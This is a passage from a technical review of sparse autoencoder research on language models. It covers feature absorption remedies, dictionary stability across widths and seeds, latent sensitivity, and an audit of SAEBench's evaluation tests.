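*OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) discourages absorption without nesting by penalizing latents that have similar decoder directions. In the earlier example, complete absorption gives the "short" latent the direction f₁ + f₂, which has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the S latent. Separate latents for f₁ and f₂ have a similarity of zero, so the penalty favors them.

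The penalty also targets *feature composition*, where one latent represents a combination such as "red triangle" instead of separate latents representing "red" and "triangle". Comparing every pair of latents would take a lot of computation, since 65,536 latents form more than two billion pairs. According to *MetaSAEs* (2026), OrtSAE compares latents only within chunks of the decoder matrix, and the computation it needs grows in proportion to the number of latents.

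Compared with traditional SAEs, OrtSAE reduced absorption by 65% and composition by 15%, and found 9% more distinct features. It was 6% better at removing spurious correlations and performed about as well on other tasks. Matryoshka training reduced absorption by about 90% relative to BatchTopK, but the experiments used different SAEs, so the two percentages can't be used to rank the methods. OrtSAE also lacks the narrow inner levels that cause hedging in Matryoshka SAEs. But if a subject model represents related concepts in similar directions, OrtSAE's penalty would push the latents for those concepts apart and away from the model's features.

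*MetaSAEs* uses a narrower criterion. It trains a second SAE on the decoder columns of the main one and penalizes columns that the second SAE can rebuild from a few of its latents. Two latents in the main SAE may then point in similar directions as long as neither can be rebuilt this way. The method reduced how often latents fire together and improved automated interpretability scores. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) disrupts the co-occurrence patterns in the text that make absorption advantageous, which reduced absorption on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B.

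*C²R* (2026) compares several remedies. Its own method, which penalizes inconsistency between samples, had better absorption and composition scores than BatchTopK, Matryoshka and OrtSAE, including on a subject model with 8 billion parameters, though its lead over OrtSAE on composition was marginal. A new method usually does well in the paper that introduces it, so an independent test would be more convincing.

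### Building the hierarchy into the encoder

Matryoshka SAEs order latents from general to specific but do not record which specific latent belongs to which general one. Hierarchical SAEs build these relations into the architecture. In the *Digging Deeper* (2026) version, a top-level encoder selects k general latents. Each of these has its own small dictionary, from which a separate encoder selects a few sub-latents. A sub-latent can contribute only when its parent is active, so it can't replace its parent the way the "short" latent replaced the S latent.

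*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) describes an earlier two-level design that also penalizes the error of the top level alone, much as a two-level Matryoshka SAE would. Without this term, the top-level latents could serve only as switches for the latents below them. A second penalty pushes each top-level latent's encoder direction to be perpendicular to the other latents' decoder directions. This penalty was meant to discourage duplicates, such as several latents for "dog", but it also proved very effective against dead latents.

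Concepts often have more than one parent, which a fixed tree cannot represent. "Lily", for example, is both a female name and a word starting with L. When Bussmann and colleagues traced latents across SAEs of increasing width, they often found specific latents that matched several general ones, and they kept only the closest match so they could draw a tree. If a hierarchical SAE places a "Lily" latent under female names, that latent can still absorb the "starts with L" feature.

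Requiring a child to fire only with its parent doesn't guarantee that the two are related in meaning, either. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives evidence of unrelated pairs that meet this requirement. For example, a latent that fires on very many tokens will be active whenever any of many unrelated latents fires. *Tree SAE* therefore also requires the decoder directions of both parent and child to align with the representation of the child's concept, and lets children be reassigned to different parents during training.

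## Dictionaries compared across widths and random seeds

Templeton and colleagues found that wider dictionaries contained latents for rarer concepts, but also several latents where a narrower dictionary had one. To estimate how many of a wider SAE's extra latents carry new information, researchers can train several SAEs on the same activations and compare their latents.

### What the extra latents contribute

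In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask trained eight SAEs with an L1 penalty on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304. For each latent in a wider SAE, they found the most similar decoder direction in a narrower one. They then added the latent to the narrower SAE and measured the change in reconstruction error. The error should fall if the latent adds new information and rise if it repeats existing information, because the SAE then adds the same component twice.

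These are the results of adding each latent of the 1,536-latent SAE to the 768-latent one:

| Highest cosine similarity to the narrower SAE | Latents | Lowered the error | Raised the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less | 657 | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 | 879 | 281 | 598 |

Bussmann and Leask call the 657 latents *novel*. One of them fires on "make sure". Its closest match in the narrower SAE has a similarity of 0.35 and fires on words such as "suggest" and "note". Adding all 657 lowered the error by almost 10%. The other 879 are *reconstruction latents*, which re-encode information that the narrower SAE already captures.

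Some latents in the wider SAE re-describe information the narrower SAE already captures, and these can replace their counterparts in the narrower SAE. Most of these swaps raise the error when made alone, but they nearly always lower L0, because the wider SAE describes the same information with fewer active latents. Adding all the novel latents, which capture information the narrower SAE misses, and then making all the swaps turns the narrower SAE into the wider one.

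The post reports a novel share of about 35%, although it is 43% for this pair. The researchers set the cutoff at 0.7 because the effect on error tends to change sign near it, but nearly a third of the re-describing latents still lowered the error. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with two Gemma Scope SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* and had to lower the cutoff to 0.4. In both models, the two groups differ on average in their effect on error, but their sizes depend partly on where the cutoff is set.

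Bussmann and Leask also built "Frankenstein" SAEs by collecting novel latents from successively wider dictionaries and retraining the decoder. One with 40,214 latents had a lower reconstruction error than the ordinary SAE with 98,304. But Frankenstein SAEs also activate many more latents per token. One with 10,485 latents had an L0 of 110, against 44 for an ordinary SAE with 12,288. Training an ordinary SAE with a weaker L1 penalty would also have reduced its error while raising its L0.

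### Decomposing latents into other latents

Some re-describing latents resembled several latents in the narrower SAE, which feature splitting doesn't explain. Leask and colleagues suspected feature composition, as in the "red triangle" latents that OrtSAE's penalty discourages. If objects come in three colors and three shapes, six latents (one for each color and one for each shape) can represent any object with two active. Nine latents, one for each combination, can do it with only one active, so a sparsity penalty favors the nine once the dictionary is large enough to hold them.

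*Meta-SAEs* are trained on the decoder directions of ordinary SAEs to test whether their latents are combinations of simpler ones. One meta-SAE had 2,304 *meta-latents* and used about four of them for each of the 49,152 latents in a GPT-2 SAE. It decomposed a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

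In a broader test, GPT-4o mini received descriptions of the meta-latents active for one latent and picked that latent's description from five options. It was right for 73% of 1,000 random latents, compared with 20% expected by chance. The meta-latents' directions were also similar to those of the latents in an ordinary SAE of about the same width. Replacing each meta-latent's direction with its closest match from the ordinary SAE, then retraining the encoder, made the meta-SAE's reconstructions only slightly worse.

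### Is there a right width?

Leask and colleagues argue from these experiments that SAEs do not find *canonical* units, meaning a set that is unique, complete and atomic (impossible to divide further). Narrow SAEs are incomplete, because wider ones contain novel latents. The latents of wide SAEs are not atomic, because many of them decompose into latents like those of a narrower SAE. Widening an SAE to make it more complete therefore makes its latents less atomic, and no single width gives a canonical set. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task.

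The evidence that SAE dictionaries are incomplete is strong. Each wider SAE in the stitching experiments had novel latents, and even the far larger 34-million-latent dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet lacked latents for many London boroughs.

The case against atomicity is weaker. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, although this is well above chance, since the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain less than 10% of another random direction in GPT-2's 768 dimensions. Overlapping directions also do not prove that the model builds "Einstein" out of "scientist" and "Germany", because GPT-2 may have a single feature for Einstein whose direction lies close to those of related concepts. Leask and colleagues did not intervene on the model to test which is true.

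Some of the decomposition may also come from absorption. The capital-E component in the Einstein latent looks like the "starts with S" component that Chanin and colleagues found in the latent for "short". If absorption caused this, a training method that reduces absorption could make latents more atomic without changing the width. So the argument is convincing for ordinary SAEs but doesn't rule out a canonical set from some other method. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they studied only two language models and no very wide SAEs.

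### When a feature is a curve or a surface

Both experiments treat a feature as a single direction, but some features may need more than one. Leask and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-2's representations of the days of the week form a cycle when reconstructed from a cluster of SAE latents. Michaud and colleagues (2025) consider how a *feature manifold* like this one, whose values lie along a curve or surface, can take up more latents as an SAE grows.

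A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that a feature's values lie anywhere on a circle of radius one, and that the SAE activates one latent to represent each value. With m latents spaced evenly around the circle, the average squared error is about π²/(3m²), which is 0.03 for 10 latents and 0.008 for 20. The error never reaches zero, so another latent always helps a little. The improvement from one more latent is roughly

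2π²/(3m³)

on each token where the feature is present. A new latent for an ordinary feature of strength one removes an error of 1 whenever that feature occurs. If the circular feature occurs on 1% of tokens and the ordinary one on one token in ten million, the two improvements are equal at m ≈ 87. Training to reduce the error would place almost 90 latents on the circle before giving the rare feature its first. For a sphere, the same calculation gives about 450.

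Three latents pointing 120 degrees apart could reconstruct every point on the circle exactly, but most points would need two active latents. A strict limit on L0 favors many latents that fire one at a time.

An SAE could therefore gain many live latents and steadily reduce its error while representing few additional features. Nobody has established how much of a large dictionary represents manifolds. In the comments on the stitching post, its authors report that one weekday latent in the 768-latent SAE became separate latents for individual days in the 49,152-latent SAE, and that other latents fired on several days. This is the expected pattern, but the splitting has a natural end because there are only seven days, whereas a continuous quantity, such as position in a text, sets no such limit.

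### Sensitivity on new text

Whatever the extra latents represent, they are useful as detectors only if they fire on new examples. Earlier tests of sensitivity usually started from a written description of the latent, so a low score could mean either a poor latent or a poor description. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoid descriptions altogether:

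1. Search 2 million tokens for 15 short passages on which the latent fires, 10 of them the strongest examples and 5 sampled with more weight on strong activations.
2. Give these passages to GPT-4.1 mini, with the activating tokens marked, and have it write 10 similar texts.
3. Run the new texts through the subject model and the SAE.
4. Record the share of texts on which the latent fires.

The new texts might miss whatever the latent responds to. To check, human annotators, including one of the researchers, compared texts with a latent's real examples without knowing where each text came from. They judged 79% of 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the latent to be indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it. The generated texts shared runs of five or more tokens with the real examples slightly less often than the real examples did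 with one another, so GPT-4.1 mini was not simply copying.

Tian and colleagues applied the test to 29 Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 at a width of 65,000, and between 0.85 and 0.87 at 1 million. Latents in the widest SAEs failed to activate on about twice as many of the new texts as those at 65,000. Sensitivity also fell with width in seven types of smaller SAE, including Matryoshka SAEs. Since Matryoshka training greatly reduces absorption, absorption is probably not the only cause of the decline.

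These averages exclude any latent with fewer than 15 examples in the 2 million tokens, and any that often stopped firing when the researchers shortened its passages. These exclusions removed 51% of the sampled latents at a width of 65,000 and 79% at 1 million, so the score for the widest SAEs describes about a fifth of their latents, mostly common ones that need little context. The decline remained when the researchers controlled for how often latents fire, but the test did not cover the rarest latents, which are a main reason for training a wide SAE.

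A good interpretability score does not guarantee high sensitivity. Among the latents tested in one SAE with 1 million latents, 1,347 scored at least 0.9 for automated interpretability, but 82 of these (6%) fired on at most half of the new texts.

### Rare latents in TopK autoencoders

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trained TopK SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 and grouped the latents by how often they fired. They measured a latent's sensitivity as how often it still fired on paraphrases of texts that had activated it.

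| Width and k | Rare latents | Common latents |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 latents, k = 32 | 0.650 | 0.998 |
| 12,288 latents, k = 128 | 0.585 | 0.956 |

"Common" latents fire on at least half of the activation vectors, so they would usually fire on a paraphrase regardless of what they represented. Even "rare" latents fire on 0.5% to 5% of the vectors, which is frequent compared with latents in Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries. The test also averages the activations of all the tokens in a text into one vector, although the SAEs were trained to reconstruct the activations of single tokens.

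Width and k both grew fourfold between the rows of the table, so Huang and colleagues also trained SAEs with every combination of three widths and three values of k. Rare-latent sensitivity, averaged over the widths, fell from 0.645 at k = 32 to 0.497 at k = 128. It varied little with width, staying between 0.570 and 0.589 when averaged over k. They conclude that the decline is caused by k, the number of active latents. However, the widths covered only a fourfold range. On Gemma-2-9B, where k stayed at 64, widening the SAE from 16,384 to 65,536 latents lowered rare-latent sensitivity from 0.672 to 0.647.

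The result for k is the opposite of Tian and colleagues' finding that SAEs with a higher L0 had more sensitive latents. They saw the same general trend in smaller SAEs of several types, so TopK selection alone doesn't explain the disagreement. Averaging tokens and sorting latents by frequency may contribute. Raising k makes latents fire more often, so the "rare" group may not contain comparable latents at each k. Nobody has yet run both tests on the same SAEs.

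Huang and colleagues trace the lost firings to the cutoff between selected and rejected latents. In the two-token example with k = 2, TopK keeps the latent with value 0.3 on token B and rejects the one with value 0.2. If a paraphrase changed these values to 0.22 and 0.25, TopK would keep the second latent instead of the first. On token A, the values on either side of the cutoff are 1.2 and 0.4, so a change of that size would not affect which latents are kept. In the widest GPT-2 SAE, active latents in the group nearest the cutoff dropped out on 94% of paraphrases, compared with 0.6% for those in the farthest group.

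Their repair, *pairwise rank stabilization*, adds a term to the training loss. For each latent i that is active on a text, the term compares its pre-activation aᵢ on the paraphrase with B, a soft maximum over the eight latents just below the paraphrase's cutoff, adjusted for their number. The penalty is proportional to

max(0, γ − (aᵢ − B))

where γ is the required lead. The latent incurs no penalty if it beats its closest competitors by at least γ.

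On texts not used to choose the method or its settings, the repair raised rare-latent sensitivity from 0.467 to 0.555. Reconstruction error rose by only about 1%, and the share of live latents hardly changed. Widening the gap at the cutoff on every input instead quadrupled the reconstruction error and made rare latents less sensitive. The repair raised sensitivity slightly on Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 0.929 to 0.946, but did not help on Gemma-2-9B. Huang and colleagues did not test whether the repaired latents are easier to interpret.

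### Training the same autoencoder twice

Even at a fixed width, a dictionary is unique only if a second training run produces the same latents. Leask and colleagues found that 94% of latents had a close match in another GPT-2 SAE of the same width. Paulo and Belrose got a much lower figure with TopK SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025).

One experiment compared two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of the sixth feed-forward block in Pythia-160M. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the random seed that set their initial weights. An algorithm paired the two SAEs' latents one-to-one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once for encoder directions and once for decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least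 0.7 each time.

SAEs trained on Pythia-160M with different random seeds shared only 42% of their latents. Across nine runs, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE appeared in none of the other eight. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%, but both the model and the width had changed, so the lower figure can't be attributed to either alone. On Pythia-160M, overlap fell as width or k (the number of latents active per token) increased, and rose with longer training.

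SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, both ReLU and Gated, had more latents in common than TopK SAEs did, even at similar sparsity. This helps to explain the 94%, which came from L1-trained SAEs that were often much narrower. Low overlap also affects the stitching method. If two TopK SAEs of equal width share fewer than half of their latents, many latents in a wider one would look novel only because that SAE came from a different run.

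Shared latents had better interpretability scores on average, but some unshared ones were easy to describe. One of these fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87, but the latent matched to it in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and fired on fragments of words. A researcher who trained only the second SAE might not have found a latent for these citations.

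### What the unstable latents have in common

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared 96 TopK SAEs for layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For each latent in one SAE, they calculated the share of the other 95 SAEs that had a latent with a similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The average was about 75%. Many latents reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and few fell in between.

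Removing the stable latents damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio meant to offset the unstable latents' lower activity. Descriptions of unstable latents were more often about surface details, with "substring" appearing in 39% of them, compared with 11% of descriptions of stable latents. A researcher interested in the main content of GPT-2's activations may therefore lose little by ignoring the unstable latents, but someone looking for a rare and specific concept could miss it.

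Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared, but together they occupied similar parts of the activation space in each run. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that different seeds often divide the same region in different ways. But the region's effective dimension is about 60% that of the whole space, so finding the same region is much weaker agreement than finding the same latents.

Feature manifolds would produce this pattern, since an SAE can start dividing a curve or surface at any point. But a simple circle can't account for many unmatched latents. If two runs each place four or more evenly spaced latents on it, every latent has a counterpart within 45 degrees, and the resulting similarity of at least about 0.71 counts as a match. Latents from different runs can differ more in regions with more dimensions.

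Training several SAEs can also partly remedy the instability of their latents. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from many runs, removed near-duplicates, and used those most likely to reappear to initialize a new SAE. After brief further training, the new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and had more stable latents. The method requires enough compute to train all the source SAEs.

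### Aligned training

In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) try to improve stability within a single run. For each latent, they calculate an *alignment score*, the inner product of its encoder row and its decoder column. In trained SAEs, many latents score close to one, while a substantial group scores near zero. Latents with higher alignment scores were more likely to reappear in another SAE (correlation 0.65) and tended to have somewhat better interpretability scores (correlation 0.32).

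One is a natural value for the dot product of a latent's encoder row w and decoder column d. Suppose a single latent, with no offsets, has to reconstruct the activation x = αd. It fires with strength α(w·d), so the reconstruction is α(w·d)d, which equals x only if w·d = 1.

Aligned training enforces this value for every latent. It learns an unrestricted vector a and computes the encoder row as

w = a + ((1 − a·d)/‖d‖²) d

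For example, if d = (1, 0) and a = (0.4, 0.5), the formula adds 0.6 to the first number of a and gives w = (1, 0.5), whose inner product with d is one. This constraint is looser than the tied weights of Cunningham and colleagues, because w can still differ from d in every direction perpendicular to d. Tied weights also reduced dead latents in Brzozowski and Chung's experiments, but made reconstruction worse.

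On Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, aligned training improved reconstruction and left almost no dead latents. There is less evidence that it improves stability. Brzozowski and Chung trained pairs of SAEs with 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B and measured the average similarity between each latent and its closest match. Aligned SAEs were more similar to each other than ordinary SAEs were throughout training, but Brzozowski and Chung show the difference only as a curve and don't report what share of latents the two runs had in common. Their main experiments also used 50 million tokens, less than a hundredth of what Paulo and Belrose used. Longer training makes ordinary SAEs more stable too, so the advantage might shrink.

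The constraint also does not prevent absorption. In the earlier example, complete absorption gives the "starts with S" latent the encoder direction f₁ − f₂ and the decoder direction f₁, whose inner product is one. The latent for "short", with encoder direction f₂ and decoder direction f₁ + f₂, also satisfies the constraint. Two aligned SAEs could therefore share a general latent that misses the same words in both.

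## SAEBench and the comparison of training methods

Most comparisons of training methods come from papers that introduce one of the methods. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs with seven methods under the same conditions and ran eight tests on all of them. Much of the evidence for Matryoshka SAEs comes from these tests, which have become the standard suite for comparing SAEs.

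Six of the seven methods are familiar: ReLU with an L1 penalty, Gated, TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. The seventh, p-annealing, starts with an L1 penalty and gradually moves it closer to a count of active latents. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs on the residual streams of Gemma 2 2B (layer 12) and Pythia-160M (layer 8). The SAEs had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and their L0 ranged from 20 to about 1,000. They trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens in the same order.

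### What the eight tests measure

*Loss recovered* is the measure of reconstruction described in the first section.

For the *automated interpretability score*, GPT-4o mini describes a latent, then reads 14 other passages and predicts which ones activate it. Four of the passages are chosen because they activate the latent, and ten are chosen at random. A model that always answered "no" would be right about 71% of the time, so a score of 0.8 is only about 9 percentage points above that baseline.

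*Sparse probing* trains a classifier on the few latents whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples. It covers 35 tasks from five datasets, and the main results use a single latent.

The *absorption* test revises the first-letter task. It measures the fraction of the SAE's representation of a word's first letter that comes from latents other than the main ones for that letter. If, on the word "short", the main S latent contributes 1 unit in the "starts with S" direction and the "short" latent contributes 3, the score is 0.75. Unlike the original test, this one counts partial absorption and works at every layer.

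The other four tests edit latents and observe the effect:

- *Unlearning* sets latents that fire on biology text to negative values. The score is the lowest accuracy this achieves on questions about dangerous biology while accuracy on unrelated subjects stays above 99%.
- *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses. Zeroing the latents most associated with gender should make it rely on profession. If accuracy on balanced data rises from 60% to 75%, and an unbiased classifier reaches 90%, the score is 0.5.
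- *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) uses one classifier per class, such as attorneys and dentists. It removes the latents most relevant to one class and subtracts the average loss of accuracy in the other classifiers from the loss in that class's own.
- *RAVEL* copies selected latent activations from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The aim is to make the subject model place Paris in Japan while it still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing one attribute and success at preserving the others.

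### Rankings that disagree

At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK had the best loss recovered, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU. At an L0 between 100 and 500, the first five of these methods were nearly equal.

The methods ranked differently on the other tests. Matryoshka SAEs ranked fifth on reconstruction but did best on absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP when L0 was between 40 and 200. P-annealing had less absorption than Gated SAEs despite reconstructing less well. ReLU SAEs did worst on four of the tests but had the best single-latent probing results at the largest width and an L0 above 200.

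Matryoshka SAEs were often no better than the alternatives above an L0 of 200, and their advantage on SCR did not appear on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such a small model represents concepts like professions too weakly for the test to work. The rankings had already changed once. An update to Neuronpedia's *SAEBench* (2024) page says that new methods and further tests "qualitatively alter" some findings from the first release, three months earlier.

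No single L0 was best for every test. Sparser SAEs often had better interpretability scores, but RAVEL and TPP scores were better at an L0 above 400. Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise. *Sparse but Wrong* estimated a higher L0, about 200, for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B.

### Wider dictionaries

As width increased from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, scores for loss recovered and automated interpretability generally improved for every method. Absorption got worse for every method, though only slightly for Matryoshka. SCR scores fell for most methods but generally rose for Matryoshka. The Gemma Scope SAEs, which go up to 1 million latents, followed the same pattern as the other JumpReLU SAEs. On both Gemma 2 2B and 9B, their reconstruction and interpretability scores improved with width, while absorption, SCR and TPP got worse.

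The rise in interpretability scores is direct evidence that latents stay describable as the dictionary grows. But the score is weak evidence about rare latents, because the test draws its examples from 2 million tokens, and a latent that fires once in a million tokens would fire only about twice in that sample.

Karvonen and colleagues attribute the decline in the tests of concept isolation to feature splitting. On SCR, most methods still did worse at the larger width when they varied the number of latents removed from 5 to 500, so the decline doesn't seem to occur only because a fixed number of latents is a smaller share of a wider dictionary. In that analysis, ReLU SAEs improved with width, as did Matryoshka SAEs. All the SAEs were trained on the same number of tokens, which probably left the widest ones furthest from convergence.

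### Repeating a test on the same autoencoder

These rankings are reliable only if the underlying tests are. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited the suite, which he had helped create. He examined automated interpretability, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP, along with a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets. He left out unlearning, which needs chat models, and absorption, which diagnoses one specific fault.

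He first ran each test five times on one Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed, so any variation in the scores had to come from the test. He then used the standard deviation to calculate how far apart two SAEs must score, with one run each, for the gap to be significant at the 95% level. With only five runs to estimate the noise, the threshold is about 3.93 standard deviations.

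| Test | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Probing, original datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

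On TPP, one SAE would need to score almost twice as high as another for a single comparison to be meaningful. Results were broadly similar for three other SAEs, including one for GPT-2 small and one for Llama 3.1 8B.

Part of the noise in automated interpretability comes from drawing a new random sample of 1,000 latents each time. Scoring the same 1,000 in every run halved the standard deviation. The test is precise enough to detect some effects of width. A Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents averaged 0.820, 0.019 below the one with 65,000. But Chanin did not match the two for L0, so width may not explain the whole gap.

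### Scores that fall during training

Even a repeatable test can measure the wrong thing. Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma 2 2B for 1.5 billion tokens and tested them at 28 points during training. Reconstruction, both kinds of probing, automated interpretability and the combined RAVEL score improved as training went on, but TPP and SCR got worse for all four SAEs when the tests removed 50 or more latents.

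SCR also fell for both BatchTopK SAEs when the test removed fewer latents. With 20 removed, the number Karvonen and colleagues used for their main results, their scores dropped by about 0.07 per billion training tokens, while the score of the Matryoshka SAE with k = 50 rose slightly. Some of Matryoshka's lead on SCR may therefore come from BatchTopK scores falling during training.

Scores that fall with longer training may reflect a real decline in the SAE rather than a flaw in the test. Longer training could increase splitting or absorption, which would make concepts harder to isolate. Telling these explanations apart requires SAEs of known quality.

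Chanin therefore trained 35 SAEs on synthetic activations made from known features. Chanin ranked the SAEs by how closely their decoder directions matched the true features, and checked whether each test ranked them in the same order. A rank correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

| Test | Setting | Rank correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 16 latents | 0.49 |
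| Sparse probing, combinations of features | 16 latents | 0.87 |
| TPP | 10 latents removed | −0.03 |
| SCR | 10 latents removed | 0.65 |
| SCR | 500 latents removed | −0.64 |

TPP had essentially no relation to quality at its usual setting. SCR looked acceptable with 10 latents removed, but a perfect SAE, built by hand from the true features, scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents removed, better SAEs tended to score worse. Splitting or absorption can't explain why a perfect SAE would score below trained ones, so the test is at least partly at fault. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP.

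Sparse probing did much better, but its scores can be near the maximum even when an SAE recovers the true features imperfectly. Almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on single features, although their decoder directions matched the true features only moderately, with an average cosine similarity between 0.56 and 0.79. Automated interpretability and RAVEL need real language, so Chanin could not check them this way.

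Another experiment shows that some of the tests that passed the audit cannot detect a faulty decoder. Chanin shuffled the decoder columns of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent fired as before but added another latent's direction to the reconstruction. Scores on both kinds of probing and on automated interpretability stayed practically the same, because these tests depend only on when latents fire. RAVEL fell from 0.70 to 0.29, and SCR and TPP fell to about zero. Someone who wants to edit the subject model through its latents therefore needs a test that uses the decoder, and of the three that do, only RAVEL held up in the audit.

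### Telling similar autoencoders apart

Researchers usually compare small changes to a method, which are harder to tell apart than BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. To test this case, Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many prefix lengths each training step used. He trained each variant from three random seeds and compared the differences between variants with the variation between seeds and between checkpoints.

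Only seven of 34 metrics, counting several settings of each test, clearly separated the variants. Four of the seven belong to the suite's core reconstruction group: squared error, explained variance, cosine similarity and the share of live latents. The first three of these measure nearly the same thing. The remaining three of the seven are the combined RAVEL score and probing on 113 datasets with one latent and with five. On SCR with 10 latents removed, the best variant was different for each of the three seeds, and the same was true of the original single-latent probing test.

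The variants may be equally good, so a sound test should give them similar scores. Better reconstruction would not show that one variant is better, since it can come from worse latents. But the result does mean that if a researcher trains each variant once and compares them on one of the noisier tests, the winner depends mostly on the random seed.

Probing on 113 datasets was the most reliable test of quality overall. Its scores had very little noise, improved with training, and separated the four SAEs in the longer experiment better than any other test except reconstruction. Chanin attributes this reliability to using more datasets and fitting the classifiers more carefully.

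### What remains of the rankings

Without SCR and TPP, Matryoshka SAEs lead on absorption, sparse probing and RAVEL, three of the original eight tests. The claim that they isolate concepts better as they grow loses its main support, which came from SCR.

Matryoshka SAEs' advantage on absorption looks reliable in the first-letter test. Chanin did not measure the noise in that test, but Bussmann and colleagues reported a roughly tenfold gap between Matryoshka and BatchTopK, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The finding that absorption barely worsens with width also still holds.

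The probing advantage is probably real but small. Karvonen and colleagues found that all the methods scored within a narrow range, and many gaps on the original single-latent test could be smaller than the 0.035 needed for a single comparison. But Bussmann and colleagues found Matryoshka ahead of BatchTopK at every L0, which is stronger evidence than one comparison. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs matched known synthetic features best, despite poor reconstruction, but two thirds of those features were arranged in trees, the structure Matryoshka training is designed to handle.

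The RAVEL result comes from a repeatable test, but nobody has checked that test against known features. Of the rankings of Gated, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, only the one by reconstruction has much support.

The audit also weakens the evidence in later work that relied on these scores. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* cites SCR and concept removal among its reasons for considering Matryoshka SAEs a strong candidate for large dictionaries. OrtSAE's reported gain in removing spurious correlations needs confirmation from another test. In *Feature Hedging*, SCR and TPP were the two concept-removal tests that favored different level weights. That disagreement was unexplained, and it may be due more to the tests than to the weights.

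### Labels in other languages

Automated interpretability passed most of the audit, but a description that predicts a latent's behavior on the test passages may fail on other text. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) examined descriptions of latents from Gemma Scope 2 SAEs trained on Gemma 3 27B, using the public directory Neuronpedia.

Serbian makes a precise test possible because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and software can convert one to the other without changing a word. Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, added paraphrases, and had native speakers check them. He then selected latents that fired at the end of both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and whose descriptions referred to content, not to a language or a form of words. If such a description is right, the latent should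 also fire on the other versions of the sentence. These are the shares of cases in which it did not:

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, latents failed to fire on Serbian text about four times as often as on reworded English. For example, a latent described as "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. The results were nearly the same whether Claude Sonnet or Gemini Flash Lite wrote the descriptions, which suggests that the misses come from the latents rather than the choice of describing model.

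The selection exaggerates the gap between languages, because every latent had already fired on the sentence in English and Russian. It does not affect the comparison between the two Serbian scripts, where the Cyrillic miss rate at layer 53 was 1.35 times the Latin rate. Karne suggests that Gemma saw little Cyrillic Serbian in training. The SAE's training text could also have contained little of it, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. These SAEs had an L0 of 10 to 20, and Tian and colleagues found latents less sensitive at low L0, so denser SAEs might miss fewer cases.

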